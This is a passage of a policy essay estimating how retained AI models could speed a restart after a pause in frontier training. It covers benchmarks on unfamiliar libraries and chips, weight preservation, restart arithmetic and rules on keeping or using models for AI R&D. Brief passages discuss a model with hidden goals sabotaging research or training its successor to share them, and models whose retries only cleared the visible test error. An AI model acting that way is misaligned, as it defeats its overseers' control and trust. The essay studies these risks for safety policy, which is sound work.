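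Stronger models have the same weakness in a milder form. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86% on those that had changed. The largest Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, scored 80% and 69%. Describing what the function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but naming the library version made no measurable difference.

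Cipollone and colleagues also explain that access to documentation is only a partial remedy, because an agent looks something up only when it detects that it lacks information. If it doesn't detect that a function has changed, it writes the old version, and if that still runs, no error message prompts a search. A team could make the agent check every function against the installed library, which would be slow but require no expertise.

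*VersiCode* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o struggled to write version-specific code. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of help on 328 such problems. The table below shows the percentage of problems solved on hidden tests. In the third column the model was given retrieved documentation, and in the last it was given the error from one test and tried again.

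| Model | No help | Documentation | Error message and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, a period covered by most of the models' training data, so the difficulty was in keeping versions apart. Running the code helped more than reading about it. However, retries improved results more on the test the models could see than on the hidden ones, so some of the repairs only removed the visible error.

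### Code for unfamiliar chips

A new chip can be a bigger change than a new library. Huawei's Ascend chips are a reasonable stand-in for hardware that a retained model has hardly seen, because public data contains little code in their programming language, AscendC, as *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) notes. An AscendC programmer has to cut the data into tiles that fit a small on-chip memory, copy each tile in, do the calculation and copy the result out, using queues to keep the steps in order. A tile of the wrong size can stop the program from compiling or make it crash.

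*AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which models asked to write AscendC directly got less than 5% of kernels right. In the paper's own system, the model first writes in a simpler language, with examples by human experts to copy from, and then translates the code into AscendC in stages. This produced correct kernels 90.4% of the time, and 46.2% of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's.

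In *AgenticCANN*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added information piece by piece. They used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a common kernel that rescales the numbers passing through a layer.

| Information supplied | Attempts that worked | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None about the chip | 0% | – |
| How the chip is programmed | 40% | 1.12× |
| Hardware limits as well | 60% | 1.85× |
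| A worked example as well | 80% | 2.41× |
| The full set, fitted to each stage of the work | 90% | 2.71× |

The full prompt was only about 800 tokens, little more than a page, but somebody had to know what to include. Qiu and colleagues warn that a model given whole manuals tends to miss the important limits. They also found that compiler errors were little help to a model without this background, because it could not tell what the errors meant. The same method got 56% on a kernel that combines two operations and 0% on one that has to stretch a small array to match a larger one.

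Experience helps as well. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents Huawei's own benchmark, cites a system called EvoKernel that raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83% by keeping a memory of earlier attempts. Another project trained a model further using feedback from the chip. As a result, the share of medium-difficulty tasks on which at least one of ten tries compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%.

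*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) deals with kernels that compile but give wrong numbers. Its agent repeatedly examines the errors, proposes a fix and tests it. A retained model could do this kind of work on a chip nobody has explained to it, provided there is a slow but trusted version of the calculation to compare with.

Getting the code to run fast is harder. *AscendOptimizer* (2026) learns from good kernels by removing one optimization at a time, measuring the slowdown, and recording which optimizations mattered. Its kernels were on average 1.21 times as fast as the open-source originals. In *AscendGYM* (2026), on the easiest of the planned tasks, about 70% of the combinations of model and harness gave existing kernels an average speedup of less than 1.2 times. Some of the original kernels may not have had much room for improvement.

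The strength of the retained model probably matters more here than on ordinary work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compared six agents with similar scores on mainstream coding tests and found that their scores differed widely on obscure languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

### One, five and ten years after December 2026

Suppose a pause begins in December 2026 and a company keeps a model with a cutoff in that month. Published chip roadmaps cover the first few years of the pause. Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and an all-new design, Feynman, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's public roadmap ends there. Huawei plans to release two versions of the Ascend 960 in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and the 970 in 2028. Peddie (2026) reports in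 *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has now also named a chip for 2029, the 980.

Everything later in the table is an assumption, as are all the entries on libraries. The table also assumes that companies are allowed to keep designing AI chips during the pause.

| Length of pause | Chips the model has never used | Changes in libraries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Rubin Ultra, both Ascend 960s | A year of routine updates |
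| 5 years | Also Feynman, Ascend 970 and 980, and about two further generations | Many changed functions, perhaps a new major version of PyTorch |
| 10 years | Probably every chip on sale | Possibly a different main library |

After one year, the model would hardly be out of date. Its training data would include the announcements of the new chips, and the team could still buy 2026 chips and install 2026 software. If the team preferred the new hardware, manuals would cover the renamed functions and the new number formats, such as HiF4, which the Ascend 960 adds according to an older roadmap published by Tom's Hardware. Making kernels fast would take trial and error, as would adjusting the communication between chips, since Nvidia's 2027 racks hold 144 chip packages instead of 72.

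After five years, the team would probably have to use chips with an unfamiliar design. The model could learn the programming language, memory limits and function names from manuals, much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did from its page of notes. The team would have to test which low-precision formats are safe for a run lasting weeks. Manuals rarely include this information, and Cursor's trouble with fast division appeared only after about a hundred training steps.

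The computing for this would be inexpensive. Qiu and colleagues used 350,000 tokens to write and tune one simple kernel with their more token-efficient method, and 4.18 million with a fully tool-using agent. At those rates, a hundred kernels would take 35 million to 418 million tokens. Harder kernels would need more, but even ten times as many tokens would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

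After ten years, the model would rely on documentation for almost everything it used. Its knowledge of the main steps, such as cleaning data, choosing a learning rate and saving checkpoints, should still be good, because these depend little on the brand of chip. Its training would not cover how large clusters of chips made in 2036 fail. If the pause had kept everyone from building such clusters, nobody would have learned this, so the manuals could not cover it either.

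### Keeping the file, the software and the chips

A retained model is useful only if somebody can still open the file and run it. Storage is cheap, but the copies need regular checks. Suppose a drive has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If a company stores three copies and doesn't check them for ten years, each has a 40% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. If someone checks every year and replaces any failed copy, the company loses the model only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of that over ten years is about 10 × 0.05³, or 0.1%. Both figures assume that the drives fail independently, so the copies should not all be in the same building.

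Losing the encryption keys may be a bigger risk than drive failure. A company that encrypts its weights to prevent theft can read them only with the key, and a pause might disperse the few people who know where it is and how to use it. Splitting the key among several trustees could reduce this risk, as long as they occasionally test that it still works.

The software needed to run a model is less durable than the model file. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) lists what its agents' models needed to run on one Ascend system, including Python 3.11.14, driver 25.5.1 and a pre-release version of the program that serves the model. A company can save all of this as one disk image, but the driver works only with certain chips and operating systems. New tools can also fail on old software. Cipollone and colleagues had to leave SciPy 1.5, released in 2020, out of their benchmark because their tools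 could not read its documentation files or inspect the installed package.

Meanwhile the chips would wear out. Data-center owners commonly write off AI servers after five or six years, though many would run for longer. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had about 466 failures on 16,384 chips. If every failure had been a dead chip, the cluster would have lost about 19% of its chips a year. That figure is pessimistic because a restart or a software fix is often enough, so the true rate must be much lower, at least while the chips are young. The table shows how many chips would be left from a cluster of 10,000, with no replacements.

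| Yearly losses | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 9,500 | 7,700 | 6,000 |
| 19% (pessimistic) | 8,100 | 3,500 | 1,200 |

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fits on about 32 H100s, with some memory left over for running it, so 1,200 surviving chips could run 37 copies. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 such chips could also train a large checkpoint on two trillion more tokens in about ten weeks. Fans, power supplies and network parts would need replacing too, and most owners would have sold or scrapped the cluster long before then. But a group that kept old chips together with their old software would avoid most of the aging problem, because the model's knowledge would still match the machines it worked on.

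### Promises to keep the weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were other than storing expertise, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions users who value particular models, research on old models, and risks to safety and to the models' welfare. Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

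A stored model may not be usable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models available again someday. The cost of running models rises roughly in line with their number, so the company usually shuts older ones down. According to The Decoder, it made an exception for Opus 3 because the model was popular. In a LessWrong discussion of the policy, a reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, but conceded that this would cost more if the software they depend on were hard to install. If a company wanted to use a model after a pause, restarting it every year would be a good test of the keys, software and chips together.

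Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, relays the objection that Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over. The objection matters more in a pause, which could bankrupt companies that depend on selling new models. A treaty could also require Anthropic to delete weights it has promised to keep. Open-weight models don't depend on their developer's promise, but someone still has to maintain at least one copy.

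### Whether new manuals are enough

A retained model won't know next year's chips, but it may be able to learn them as engineers do, by reading manuals and trying things out. Experiments support this fairly well for small pieces of code. A page of notes raised the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kernels that worked from zero to 90%, and documentation roughly doubled the success rate of much weaker models on new library functions. A current agent can also test its code on the chip, which most of the models in the library tests could not do.

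A model is worse than a good engineer at detecting that something has changed. It also does not retain what it reads in a manual, so the team has to keep notes for it or, if the pause allows, train it further on the new material. Its code may also work but run slowly. If its kernels ran at half the proper speed, the 17-day run in the earlier example would take 34 days. The extra 17 days would be expensive but would add little to a breakout time of two or three years.

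The team would also have help with what the old model's training data doesn't cover. A pause would disperse the people who train frontier models, but programmers would still be using the current chips and libraries for permitted work. Companies might also have trained smaller models below the cap, with later cutoffs. A team could have one of these write the code for the new chips while the old frontier model planned the training run.

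Aging would cause the most trouble when the team scaled up. Programmers doing permitted work would have used the new chips only in modest numbers, and the retained model would have been trained on text about huge clusters of older chips. Neither the programmers' experience nor the model's training data would cover how 100,000 of the new chips behave when they train one model together for months, so the team would have to learn that during the run.

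## How much restart time a retained model could save

A retained model can speed up the writing of training code and the search for faults, but it cannot make chips arrive sooner or a five-month training run finish in one. How much time it saves depends on how much of a restart is engineering and how much is waiting:

restart time = *W* + *E* / *s*

With a retained model, a restart would take *W* + *E*/*s*. *W* is the time needed to get chips, connect them to power and run the training, which nobody can speed up. *E* is the time experienced people would need to do the engineering work without a model, and *s* is how many times faster they work with one. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a program runs faster.

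Suppose an experienced team without a model would need 24 months: five to get chips and power, five to train, and 14 for engineering. Training the earlier example with 200 billion active weights would take about five months on 10,000 chips. If a model makes the engineering four times faster, the restart takes 10 + 14/4 = 13.5 months.

| Speed-up of the engineering | Restart time in months |
|---|---|
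| None | 24 |
| 2 times | 17 |
| 4 times | 13.5 |
| 10 times | 11.4 |
| 100 times | 10.1 |

If agents did all the engineering instantly, the restart would still take at least ten months. Making the engineering four times faster would achieve three-quarters of the possible saving.

A team that continues from a checkpoint instead of training anew might cut the ten months to just under nine, because training on two trillion more tokens could take only a week.

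The formula also leaves out the work that engineers can do while waiting for the chips. If none of the engineering depended on having the chips, the restart would take 19 months without a model and 10 with one, and any speed-up beyond 2.8 times would save no more time. In practice, engineers can write most of the code early but cannot test it at full size until the cluster is running, so with a fourfold speed-up the restart would take between 10 and 13.5 months.

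### People to direct and check the agents

A fourfold speed-up is a fair guess for a lab that still has its staff. It was the median estimate in Anthropic's poll of its research teams, although Anthropic thought the true gain was smaller. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes figures showing that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If an agent got as much done in a day as a person, and directing the agents took no time, each researcher would get through about four days' work in a day.

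Directing retained models takes time. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an agent that can do a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, if somebody points it in the right direction and steers it as it works. After a long pause, few people may still know which direction is right.

To estimate the effect on restart time, we divide the 14 months of engineering into two months of directing and checking, which people have to do themselves, and 12 months of other work, which agents do eight times faster. An experienced team then needs 2 + 12/8 = 3.5 months, the same as with the fourfold speed-up. We also assume that a team with few experts takes three times as long to direct and check the work, and that a team short of chips can run only a third as many agents.

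| Team with a retained model | Directing and checking | Agents' work | Chips, power and training | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, enough chips for agents | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Few experts | 6 | 1.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Experienced, few chips for agents | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 16.5 |
| Few experts and few chips for agents | 6 | 4.5 | 10 | 20.5 |

With a retained model, losing the experts adds four months to the restart. Without one, a team that took three times as long on all the engineering would need 42 months for that work and 52 in total, so losing the experts would add 28 months. On these assumptions, the model saves 24 months, which supports the repository argument fairly well.

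One generous assumption is that agents work as well for beginners as for experts, apart from the slower supervision. If the beginners overlooked a fault that spoiled the main training run, they would have to repeat the run, which a better model cannot shorten, and the restart would take 22.5 months instead of 17.5.

A more pessimistic assumption is that each expert can direct only a limited number of agents and beginners cannot direct any. A fourfold speed-up would then offset the loss of at most three-quarters of the experts, so a team left with 12 or 13 of its 50 experts would again need 24 months. The real constraint is probably less severe, because beginners learn and agents can check some of each other's work.

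### Chips for running the agents

OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, $600 pays for 200 to 240 chip-hours, or eight to ten chips running all day. At that rate, a team of 50 would need roughly 400 to 500 chips for its agents. The real number is probably lower, because customer prices cover more than the cost of the chips.

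This is a small share of the chips at a company with 10,000, but up to half of those at a secret project with 1,000. If the agents kept running throughout the ten-week checkpoint extension described earlier, it could take 20 weeks. The project could avoid most of this delay by doing the engineering first and turning the agents off during the main run, but that would leave fewer agents to watch for faults. Agents also increase demand for chips by making experiments easy to start. OpenAI's active experimenters were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

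### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public attempt to put dates on secret AI development during a slowdown. It describes Plan A, a scenario for what the group thinks governments should do. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. People keep using AI in the meantime. Companies run their models in data centers that both countries can inspect, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at about the level of the best human experts.

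Plan A assumes that one side will cheat if it can. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains that inspectors would find the big data centers by their size and power use, and trace most other chips through manufacturers' sales records. This would account for an estimated 98.5% of the chips. A government could hide the other 1.5% and use them to train dangerous AI, but he says this would take "somewhere north of a decade". Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects.

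One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. A reader worked out that this project would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, but could not see why it would take so long. By the reader's count, an open race would reach superintelligence in 2031, only a year after the deal takes full effect. The covert project therefore seems to need more than ten years to do one year's work, even though it starts with AI that is already in wide use and can read everyone else's research, which Plan A makes public.

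The AI Futures Project replied that much of the progress comes from computing power, which the covert project has very little of. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The covert project has one two-hundredth of the amount used for research. Algorithms can leak, unlike chips, so Plan A is also designed to get most of its progress from bigger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms.

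In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one of the people behind the model gave a different comparison. They estimated around a 10% chance that a covert project would match the best human experts by 2040 without detection, and about a 50% chance that the whole deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. They expected a covert project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, and to find it very hard to use the best legal models for secret research because inspectors would be monitoring their use.

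If progress were proportional to chips, a project with a thirtieth of the labs' computing would need 30 years to do a year of their work. An estimate of 13 or 14 years is much shorter, so the reader's complaint seems to me only partly fair. Another critic in the same comments thinks the timetable is too slow, and expects millions of AIs as able as the best human experts to bring superintelligence within a few years, whatever the regulations. Someone else asked about a rush to build a brain-like design that needed far fewer chips. The reply was that people have long thought about such designs without success, and that such sudden gains are rare.

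Lost expertise has little to do with either the estimate or the objections. The replies attribute the covert project's slowness to its shortage of chips, and nobody in these exchanges suggests that it lacks people who know how to train models. The project is also trying to go well beyond the old frontier, which takes new research as well as a working pipeline. A group that only wanted to get back to the old frontier would have much less to do. It could also avoid the monitoring by running its own copy of an open-weight model, though that would use some of its hidden chips.

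Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, that the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and are still very uncertain.

### If the chip industry no longer exists

Destroying most of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, would change *W* far more than any model could change *s*. The commenter who proposed this guessed that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Engineers could rebuild the training pipeline years before then even without a retained model, so having one would save almost no time.

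A government that had secretly kept 100,000 working chips would not have to wait for chips, and the training run that takes 139 days on 10,000 chips would take it two weeks. Nearly all of its restart time would be engineering. Assuming the same 14 months of engineering work, it would need about 14.5 months to restart without a retained model and four with one. Retained models would therefore help a government that cheated much more than anyone who had kept the agreement.

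In its reply to the proposal, the AI Futures Project imagined such a government. In this scenario, ten years of better algorithms had brought a covert project within a few years of automating AI research by 2040, while talks on restarting AI had gone nowhere. The AI Futures Project still called the proposal plausibly as good as Plan A or better, and said the outcome was not obvious either way.

The commenter was less worried. They thought that chips mostly break after about five years of use, and that there was a better than 70% chance that spies would discover the project, after which somebody would probably bomb it. Discovery is the better reason to expect such a project to fail, because better algorithms could make up for lost chips. At the yearly losses assumed earlier, 5% or a pessimistic 19%, a stock of 100,000 chips would fall to about 60,000 or 12,000 in ten years. If the project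 had made its algorithms ten times more efficient, even 12,000 chips could do slightly more than the original 100,000.

### What a short wait costs

Another estimate concerns labs that keep working and only have to wait before using their newest models. Amodei has proposed that a company should wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for its own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies these waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development.

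| Wait before using each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model and each one helps to build the next. But it is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. According to Gould and Bostock, this is because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

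This gives some support to the repository argument. If a two-month-old model can do nearly all the research work of the newest one, a group does not need the latest model to move quickly. However, two months is a small gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions that the AI Futures Project has also suggested a much longer gap, in which only AIs at least nine months old could help with AI research. An open-weight model that was six to eight months behind at the start of a pause would be closer to that case.

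The larger difference is that a waiting period leaves the engineers in their jobs and the clusters running, and a long pause would not.

### Why a forecast of acceleration is not a forecast of recovery

Forecasts of this kind estimate how much a working lab will speed up as its AI improves. Their inputs are the number of chips, the number of researchers and the efficiency of the algorithms, which only rises. A forecast of a restart would have to include an initial drop in efficiency, then estimate how much of the old efficiency a new team could use immediately and how quickly it would recover the rest.

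Lost know-how can also slow the training runs. Suppose a new team's recipe works but needs twice as much compute as the old one to reach the same result. The five months of training become ten, and the restart takes 18.5 months instead of 13.5, even though the agents do the engineering as fast as before. A forecast that assumed the old efficiency from the first day would be five months too short.

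The estimate could also understate the time saved. In a forecast of superintelligence, much of the difficulty comes from having to find new ideas, but returning to the old frontier would require few of them. Agents are better at using known methods than at inventing new ones, so they might speed up a recovery more than they speed up a frontier lab.

Some of the inputs are based on measurements, such as companies' counts of how much work agents do and benchmarks that time agents on small training jobs. Inferring faster progress from these measurements is less certain. IFP, a Washington think tank, concludes that there is empirical support for rapid movement toward fully automated AI research, but that how far this will accelerate capabilities is much less well understood. The number of hidden chips and the chance of finding them are hard to estimate because the governments hiding them would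 be trying to prevent an accurate estimate.

The inputs about lost expertise are guesses, because no one has measured whether beginners take three times as long as experts to direct and check agents, or ten times. At ten times, the restart in the 24-month example would take 31.5 months with a model, longer than the experienced team would need without one. Speeding up all the engineering by a factor of ten instead of four would save an experienced team only about two months. A trial with inexperienced supervisors would therefore improve the estimate more than another benchmark of how fast agents write code.

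## Rules on who may keep and use retained models

A retained model saves a new team time only if the team can obtain it and use it for AI R&D. Governments could restrict access or use. Their options, from strictest to loosest, are to make companies delete the weights, require that the weights be kept in supervised custody, allow any use except AI R&D, allow AI R&D only with older models, or make companies wait before using a new model for AI R&D.

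### Deletion

The breakout-time plan leans toward deleting the strongest models. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its storage and check that its servers no longer ran the model, but they could not rule out a hidden copy. The destruction of chips is easier to verify because inspectors can compare the number destroyed with the manufacturer's sales, whereas nobody has a count of a file's copies. If 1,000 people had been able to copy a model, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of having done so, the chance that no copy existed would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

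The company would also have to delete its older checkpoints, its training archive and any large collection of the model's answers, since each would help a team rebuild the model.

If the models were deleted, customers would lose the best models they had, and safety researchers would lose the ones they most needed to study. By the plan's own estimate, deletion would set everyone back only six to eight months, to the level of the best open-weight models. That is a large loss for a small gain, unless the models are too dangerous to run at all.

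### Custody

Companies could instead move their weights to a guarded site. An inspector would compute a hash of the stored file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and compare it with the hash the company had declared. Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had opened the storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, who want governments to halt work toward AI far beyond human ability.

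If the company encrypted the file and split the key between the United States and China, neither government could run the model alone. Safety researchers could still experiment on it at the site, though they would need permission and would work more slowly. The public would lose as much as if the model were deleted, at least until the pause ended.

Neither custody nor deletion would work if someone kept a hidden copy. But custody is reversible, so governments might agree to it more readily than to deletion, and a lawful restart could begin from the stored checkpoint.

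### Use without AI R&D

The MIRI draft, from November 2025, is looser. Its articles on training, chips and research let people keep existing models and go on using them. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections.

Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is slightly less compute than DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

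For those models there is a separate cap. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues explain that many of the old models' weights are public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments can stop people from changing them very much. Some jobs from earlier in this account would fare as follows:

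| Job | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on R1's answers | 5.5 × 10²¹ | Legal without approval |
| Making R1 from DeepSeek-V3 | About 1.8 × 10²³ | Over the post-training cap in total |
| Two trillion more tokens for a model with 200 billion active weights | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |

The R1 figure assumes that the chips ran as fast as they did in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also trained R1 in several runs, each of which might have been under the cap. Since the caps apply to single runs, inspectors would have to add up successive runs on the same model to stop people from training it further in small steps.

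The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the caps obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing each year. The restricted topics are better ways of training general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and designing and making better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and the technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the training caps.

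These restrictions would do little to stop a retained model from helping with a restart. They cover improvements to training methods, but a team returning to the old frontier mostly needs existing methods. The model could legally explain those methods and write the code. It could also help the team practise on runs of up to 10²² FLOP, more than 60 times the size of the pre-training job in Singularity-Bench, so only the cap on large runs would restrict the team.

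Officials would enforce the research rules mostly by keeping track of people. They would interview former AI researchers, monitor where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organizations such as former AI labs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could plausibly watch 5,000 people. But if a retained model can substitute for those researchers, ordinary programmers could do the work, and an estimate in the same draft puts the number of professional software developers worldwide at 47 million.

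Checking what a model is used for is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control their use as well as training, with more invasive inspections. OpenAI has now given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement, so models can probably already do a substantial part of AI research.

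Lifland and colleagues suggest a cruder stopgap that needs less judgement. Companies would have to use all their chips to serve outside customers, which would stop them from running agents for their own research. Auditors could check compliance by looking at what the chips are doing. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and an outside firm could use the model for AI R&D and sell the results back, so Lifland and colleagues would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

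### Older models only

In the same August 2026 proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule for American companies that would let research continue. A model could do or assist with AI R&D only if it had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, and their best guess for that number is nine. Companies could sell newer models to the public immediately.

One reason for the rule is the risk of sabotage. A model with hidden goals might tamper with research or train its successor to share those goals, and the rule would delay each model's work on its successors. The public would probably also get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society more time to react. The rule would have its largest effect if AI progress became very fast, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect it to make little difference and mind it less.

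If the best models' efficiency in the *TasteVal* experiments kept doubling every three months, a nine-month-old model would need eight times as much computing as the newest one to get the same research result. A model with an eighth of Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency would need about three and a half times as much computing as the best human expert.

Safety researchers would also have to work with weaker models unless they had an exemption. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Abuse could be hard to detect, because much research improves both safety and ability, and companies know more about their own projects than a regulator does. They therefore propose reserving some of a company's computing for safety work and making the company publish the code and results. If a company used that computing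 to make its models more capable, its competitors could read the research it had paid for.

Publishing everything is a good way to discourage cheating in a race, but it would undermine a pause that relied on expertise being lost. Anything the safety teams learned about training would be public, and a new team could find it.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

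The speed limit would be the waiting period described earlier. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei sets it at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for significantly more capable models, and would let a government agency lengthen it. He calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait an experiment.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Even a short delay can be useful for safety, since the staff Anthropic moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

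Häggström, a mathematician who wants the AI companies to stop, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and the point where nobody can control the result. Waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days in total, and he thinks even this is generous because there may be fewer than six generations left. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it regardless of what competitors do.

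By the same arithmetic, a 60-day wait would gain 360 days. This is far more than the 126 days Gould and Bostock estimate, because Häggström calculates as if all progress stops during each wait.

Waiting periods and the nine-month rule were designed to slow a race, and neither would do much in a long pause. If training stopped in December 2026, the newest models could be used for AI R&D by March 2027 under a 90-day wait, and by September 2027 under the nine-month rule. After those dates, the rules would have no further effect. A pause would need a fixed cutoff date, so that no model trained after, say, March 2026 could ever assist with AI R&D. Lifland and colleagues also mention a limit based on a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That limit would also remain in effect during a long pause.

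### Telling AI research from ordinary programming

All the looser rules require someone to decide what counts as AI R&D. Lifland and colleagues would leave that decision to auditors who can see what a company's models are doing, and they think the auditors could learn to make it with some trial and error.

An auditor reading a single request may be unable to tell whether it is for training a model, because most of the work in a training pipeline is ordinary programming. A script that removes duplicate web pages could be for a search engine or for pre-training data. A faster kernel lowers the cost of both running a model for customers and training one.

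Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, of which 1% are AI R&D. Software that flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks would produce 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones every day. Human auditors could not read 19,400 records a day in any detail, so other models would have to do most of the sorting. A company that wanted to cheat could also divide a forbidden project into hundreds of small tasks that each looked harmless.

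Auditors would do better to inspect the whole lab and compare different kinds of evidence, such as which chips ran which jobs, what commands the agents gave, where the resulting code ended up, and what employees said in private interviews. If the logs contained no AI research but the training code kept getting faster, the auditors would have reason to suspect unlogged research. Lifland and colleagues want auditors to have the same access as a privileged employee. They also think that if penalties were harsh enough, interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how a company divides its computing.

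Auditors can also repeat some of the work. Under the MIRI draft, a data center would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations. If a company had lied about 100 of its 10,000 jobs, rerunning 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, using about 3% of the original computing. But rerunning jobs would reveal only false descriptions. If the company honestly declared that an agent had written a data-cleaning script, the rerun would match, and the auditors would still have to find out what the script was for.

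Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators assess their models and safety practices. Anthropic agreed in October to assessments by METR, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. Enforcing a ban on AI R&D would be a different task, but these evaluators would already have access to the systems and be familiar with them.

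International inspections are much less advanced. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together. The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would be just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

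### The suspension of June 2026

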